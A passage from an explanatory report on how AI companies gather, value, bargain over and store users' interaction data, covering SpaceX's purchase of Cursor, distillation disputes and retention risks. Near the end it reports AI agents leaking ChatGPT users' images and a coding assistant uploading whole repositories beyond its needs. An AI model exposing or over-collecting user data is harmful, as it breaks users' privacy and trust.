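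Laboratories pay far more for feedback they order than for user traffic. Lambert puts a fairly small data contract at $500,000. At Google's implied price, that would buy about 333 billion tokens of free-tier traffic, more than any six weeks of expert annotation could produce. Laboratories pay the higher price to choose the tasks and to know that the people judging the answers are competent, neither of which they get from user traffic.

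### SpaceX's purchase of Cursor

A company can also get interaction data by buying the business that collects it. In April 2026, SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, formed a partnership with Cursor that included an option to buy it for $60 billion. If the purchase had failed, SpaceX would have owed Cursor $10 billion in cash, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Is Planning to Buy Startup Cursor 30 Days After IPO* (2026). The two companies signed a binding all-stock deal in June (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*) and completed it on August 14.

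Neither company mentioned interaction data in its main public explanation of the sale. In April, they said they would combine Cursor's software and product expertise with SpaceX's Colossus supercomputer, according to Daily Sabah's *Fresh off IPO, SpaceX to buy AI coding platform Cursor for $60B*. When the sale closed, Cursor (2026) stressed the computing power it would gain and the cheaper, stronger models it could build.

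In *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026), PitchBook expected SpaceX to use Cursor's product records and coding data to improve Grok, but it also listed Cursor's engineers, growing sales channel and valuable user base as attractions. It put the price at $60 billion, or 30 times Cursor's annualised revenue of $2 billion, compared with 25 times in Cursor's own fundraising at $50 billion. The extra $10 billion doesn't measure the value of the data, because it also had to cover control of the company and everything else SpaceX hoped to gain, and the $50 billion presumably already included some value for the data.

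SpaceX may have used Cursor's user data before it owned the company. Autobound (2026), a sales-research service, relays a report that a model card, apparently for Grok 4.6, listed anonymised records of work in Cursor as training data. Cursor says Grok 4.6 came out two days before the sale closed. The evidence is second-hand, but such training would have been possible under the April partnership.

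The sale also changed who controlled the users' records. Programmers who trusted Cursor with their data in 2025 had not chosen to give it to SpaceX. While developing a personal agent called Grok Bot for SpaceX that summer, Cursor's staff investigated whether confidential data had reached SpaceX for training, according to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*, though the investigation alone does not prove that it had.

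### Why one person has little to bargain with

One user's conversations can be worth almost nothing to a company that would pay millions for the whole collection. The invented learning curve from the comparison between a leader and its rival shows why. On that curve, cutting a million conversations to 10,000 raises the error rate from 8% to 20%. Suppose each percentage point of error costs a company with a million conversations $1 million. The table shows what the company would lose if users withdrew some of those conversations.

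| Conversations withdrawn | Company's loss | Loss per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| One | $1.59 | $1.59 |
| Half | $1.18 million | $2.37 |
| 90% | $4.66 million | $5.17 |
| 99% | $12.0 million | $12.16 |

A user acting alone can demand at most $1.59 per conversation by threatening to leave. If the company settled with everyone separately at that price, it would pay about $1.6 million for data worth $12 million to it. Users who withdraw together can demand more per conversation, because the remaining data no longer makes up for what they take away.

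An individual user has even less bargaining power when other users can supply the same data. If nine solicitors have already taught a model to include the injury exception, the tenth can't charge much for the same correction. The company could do without any one of the ten, but if all of them had refused, its model would still leave out the exception.

Substitutes limit what even a large group of users can demand. If the company could replace each conversation with expert or machine-made feedback for $2, it would pay users no more than that. In this example, a group holding half the data would already have reached the limit. Users therefore have real bargaining power only if they act together and their data is hard to reproduce.

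### Keeping corrections inside the firm

Nadella's answer, in *The Reverse Information Paradox*, is for firms not to hand over their corrections in the first place. He wants each firm to have a "trust boundary" that contains its data, records of agents' work, tests, adapted model weights and memory. Nothing should cross the boundary without the firm's consent. He recommends five measures:

- **Control.** The firm writes private tests that define good work. It also keeps its records and feedback, and the right to reuse what a model produces on its own tasks.
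- **Capability.** It builds its own training environments, in which models practise on the firm's real work without exposing it.
- **Choice.** It keeps the software that directs the work separate from any one model, so that it can still operate if it loses access to that model.
- **Cost.** It uses that separation to find the cheapest combination of model and context that does each task well.
- **Compound.** It combines the other four into a continuous learning loop.

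Private tests are probably the best value of the five. A law firm that has collected 200 old clauses and its partners' verdicts on them can compare suppliers in an afternoon, whether or not any supplier trains on its work. These tests are also useful to AI companies. OpenAI runs up to seven evaluations a week free for API customers who agree to share them, and a firm that accepts shows OpenAI how it defines good work.

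Training inside the boundary is harder to justify for a small firm. With only a few hundred corrections, the firm couldn't easily tell whether a new version was better, and it would have to repeat the work whenever it changed the base model. ITPro's *A company should be able to use a model without giving up* suggests that switching to open-source AI may make some of the measures easier. The firm would still need people who can run it, or a supplier such as Microsoft to do so.

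A strict boundary also prevents learning across firms. If fifty insurers each keep their adjusters' corrections to themselves, each has to train on its own small collection. That may suit an insurer with unusually good adjusters, but an insurer with poor ones would have gained from a common pool, as would its customers. The boundary does nothing for people using personal accounts.

### Restrictions on distillation

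Nadella also objects that learning flows in one direction. He supports developers' claim that fair use, an exception in American copyright law, lets them train on public text. But he finds it ironic that they then reserve the right to learn from customers' usage while restricting customers who want to distil their models. He thinks firms will demand the right to train their own models on the outputs they pay for.

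Standard business contracts have already removed much of the first half of this asymmetry, but the second half can still affect an ordinary firm. When the lawyer corrects a clause the model wrote, the result contains words from both, so a broad ban on training with outputs could stop the law firm from using its own corrected drafts to adapt another model.

Developers have an economic reason for such restrictions. Training a leading model is expensive, while collecting its answers is comparatively cheap. If rivals could copy a model's abilities by training on its answers, the developer might never recover the cost, and fewer companies would pay to train the next model. Publishers make a similar complaint about the developers. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) describes laboratories training models on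 scraped and sometimes pirated work, and other laboratories then trying to train on those models' outputs.

A company can lose its supplier over these disputes. Two weeks after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI ended its agreement to supply Cursor with models, effective November 12, according to a news summary on the job site Simplify. OpenAI said it couldn't trust Elon Musk's companies, citing contract violations and allegations that xAI had distilled its models. Musk dismissed the move, and Cursor's founder, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of users' traffic. OpenAI also had a competitive reason to cut off a company that SpaceX now owned.

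A compromise would let customers train on outputs from their own work but not use them to build a general competitor. This would suit the law firm, whose adapted model would draft contracts and little else. The rule would be harder to apply to Cursor, whose own work consists of an enormous number of coding sessions. A model trained on those sessions would compete directly with the models that produced the outputs. Microsoft would gain from the broader right that Nadella wants, because it sells firms the means to adapt models.

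### Paying users and bargaining together

Some researchers see users' contributions as labour and think companies should pay for them. On this view, companies get valuable data cheaply because they obtain it through what Vincent and colleagues call "billions of seemingly low-stakes data-for-service transactions with individuals".

Paying each user directly would be fair in principle but would bring most people very little. At Google's implied price, the payment might be smaller than the cost of sending it. Payment could also make the data less reliable. Users currently give feedback to get their work done, which is partly why it is useful. If they earned money for each correction, they would have a reason to invent faults, and the company would need paid reviewers or AI judges to catch the false corrections.

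Vincent and colleagues propose collective bargaining instead. They argue that competition pushes the price of information towards the cost of copying it, which is close to zero. Whoever can gather and process the most information then captures most of its value, and the people who produce it have little reason to continue. They fear that AI will speed this up and concentrate power in a few companies.

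Under their proposal, trusted intermediaries would represent large groups of producers, including journalists, scientists and users of AI products. They would negotiate over what a company may do with the data and what it must report, as well as over payment. The researchers set out what this would require:

1. Producers form joint ventures that pool their data and block other routes by which companies could get it.
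2. Regulators confirm that such ventures don't break competition law.
3. Researchers develop better estimates of how much particular data improves a model, so that members can judge an offer.
4. Designers give people workable ways to decide which data to pool and whom to trust with it.

The second step is the main legal obstacle because competition authorities may treat sellers who agree on a common price as a cartel. Vincent and colleagues expect fear of prosecution to keep producers from organising. They acknowledge that collective action could produce unhealthy labour cartels, but they prefer bargaining to regulation alone because AI companies have political influence and rules adapt slowly.

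Their argument about incentives fits journalism better than interaction data. A newspaper that can't earn money from its reporting will do less of it, but the lawyer has to fix the liability clause whether or not anyone pays for the correction. Users would keep working without payment, but they might share less of what they do. Vincent and colleagues also argue that people provide better data when they have a stake in the gains.

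Organising users would also be difficult. Members would first have to close off other routes to their data, but anyone who leaves the group could still accept a free tier. A group of ordinary chatbot users would need millions of members before a company noticed their absence. Specialists' data is harder to replace, so they could form a smaller group, but many use business accounts, where their employer decides what to share. Insurers or law firms acting together may therefore be more plausible bargainers than individuals, but also more likely to attract attention from competition authorities.

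### Open pools and duties to share

Users could also donate their conversations to a pool that anyone may use. WildChat works roughly this way, and outside researchers couldn't have run most of their experiments on user feedback without it.

An open pool of user data may not weaken the largest companies. Vincent and colleagues argue that public information is most useful to those with the capital to exploit it. OpenAI can train on a public log as easily as a start-up can, and also use its private logs. The researchers suggest that intermediaries could license a common pool to everyone except market leaders, defined much as the EU defines very large platforms. Such a licence would be hard to enforce, because a company can download a public file and train on it without telling anyone. Donors who later regret sharing a conversation also can't recall the copies.

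Governments could instead require the leading AI companies to share their user data, as an American court and the European Commission have ordered Google to do with search data. Chat logs would be harder to share safely, because people tell chatbots about illnesses and disputes at length, and a distinctive story can identify someone even after their name is removed. Privacy filters would remove many of the unusual conversations, just as they remove rare searches.

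A narrower duty would require a company to give each customer a usable copy of their own history. The customer could take it to a competitor, which would need less time to learn their preferences. This would make switching easier without exposing other people's conversations, but it would do little to help the competitor train a better general model.

### The cost of keeping conversations

Whoever holds user data holds a record that can harm the people in it, even before any model is trained on it. American law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026), a California judge ruled for OpenAI in January 2026 against a woman who claimed a trade secret, partly because she had entered it into ChatGPT and so disclosed it to people with no duty to protect it.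 Turning off training afterwards wouldn't restore the secret. Many companies have responded by banning public chatbots and moving staff to business platforms.

Companies use human reviewers to judge answers and investigate abuse, which exposes conversations to more people. A promise not to store conversations may have exceptions for abuse investigations. OpenRouter, for example, normally keeps no prompts unless a customer agrees, but it screens all requests for child sexual abuse material and may retain what it flags for human review and legally required reports. Few people would object to that exception, but it means users have no guarantee that their prompts won't be stored.

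Software can also collect more than the user expects. In July 2026, a researcher found that SpaceX's coding assistant, Grok Build, was uploading entire code repositories to the company's cloud storage, which appeared to be far more than it needed to answer requests. The company said it would delete the data, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). Developers whose repositories held passwords or access keys might still have to replace them, because someone could have copied them before the deletion.

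Two months later, AI agents leaked images belonging to ChatGPT users, according to *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026). Opting out of training offers limited protection against such leaks, since a company can store an image and lose control of it without training on it.

The length of storage matters for the same reason. Anthropic keeps consumers' conversations for 30 days if they refuse training and five years if they allow it. If a company has a 1% chance each year of exposing a stored conversation, the risk is about 0.08% over 30 days and 4.9% over five years. The 1% is invented, but with any small annual risk, storing a conversation for five years carries about 60 times the risk of storing it for 30 days.

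The company doesn't get 60 times the training value in return, because users' judgments go out of date as the model changes. It could use the judgments quickly, keep a small selection of requests and corrections after removing personal details, and delete the rest. It would then be unable to search the full archive again with a better detector. That option has some value to the company, but keeping the archive exposes users to most of the risk.
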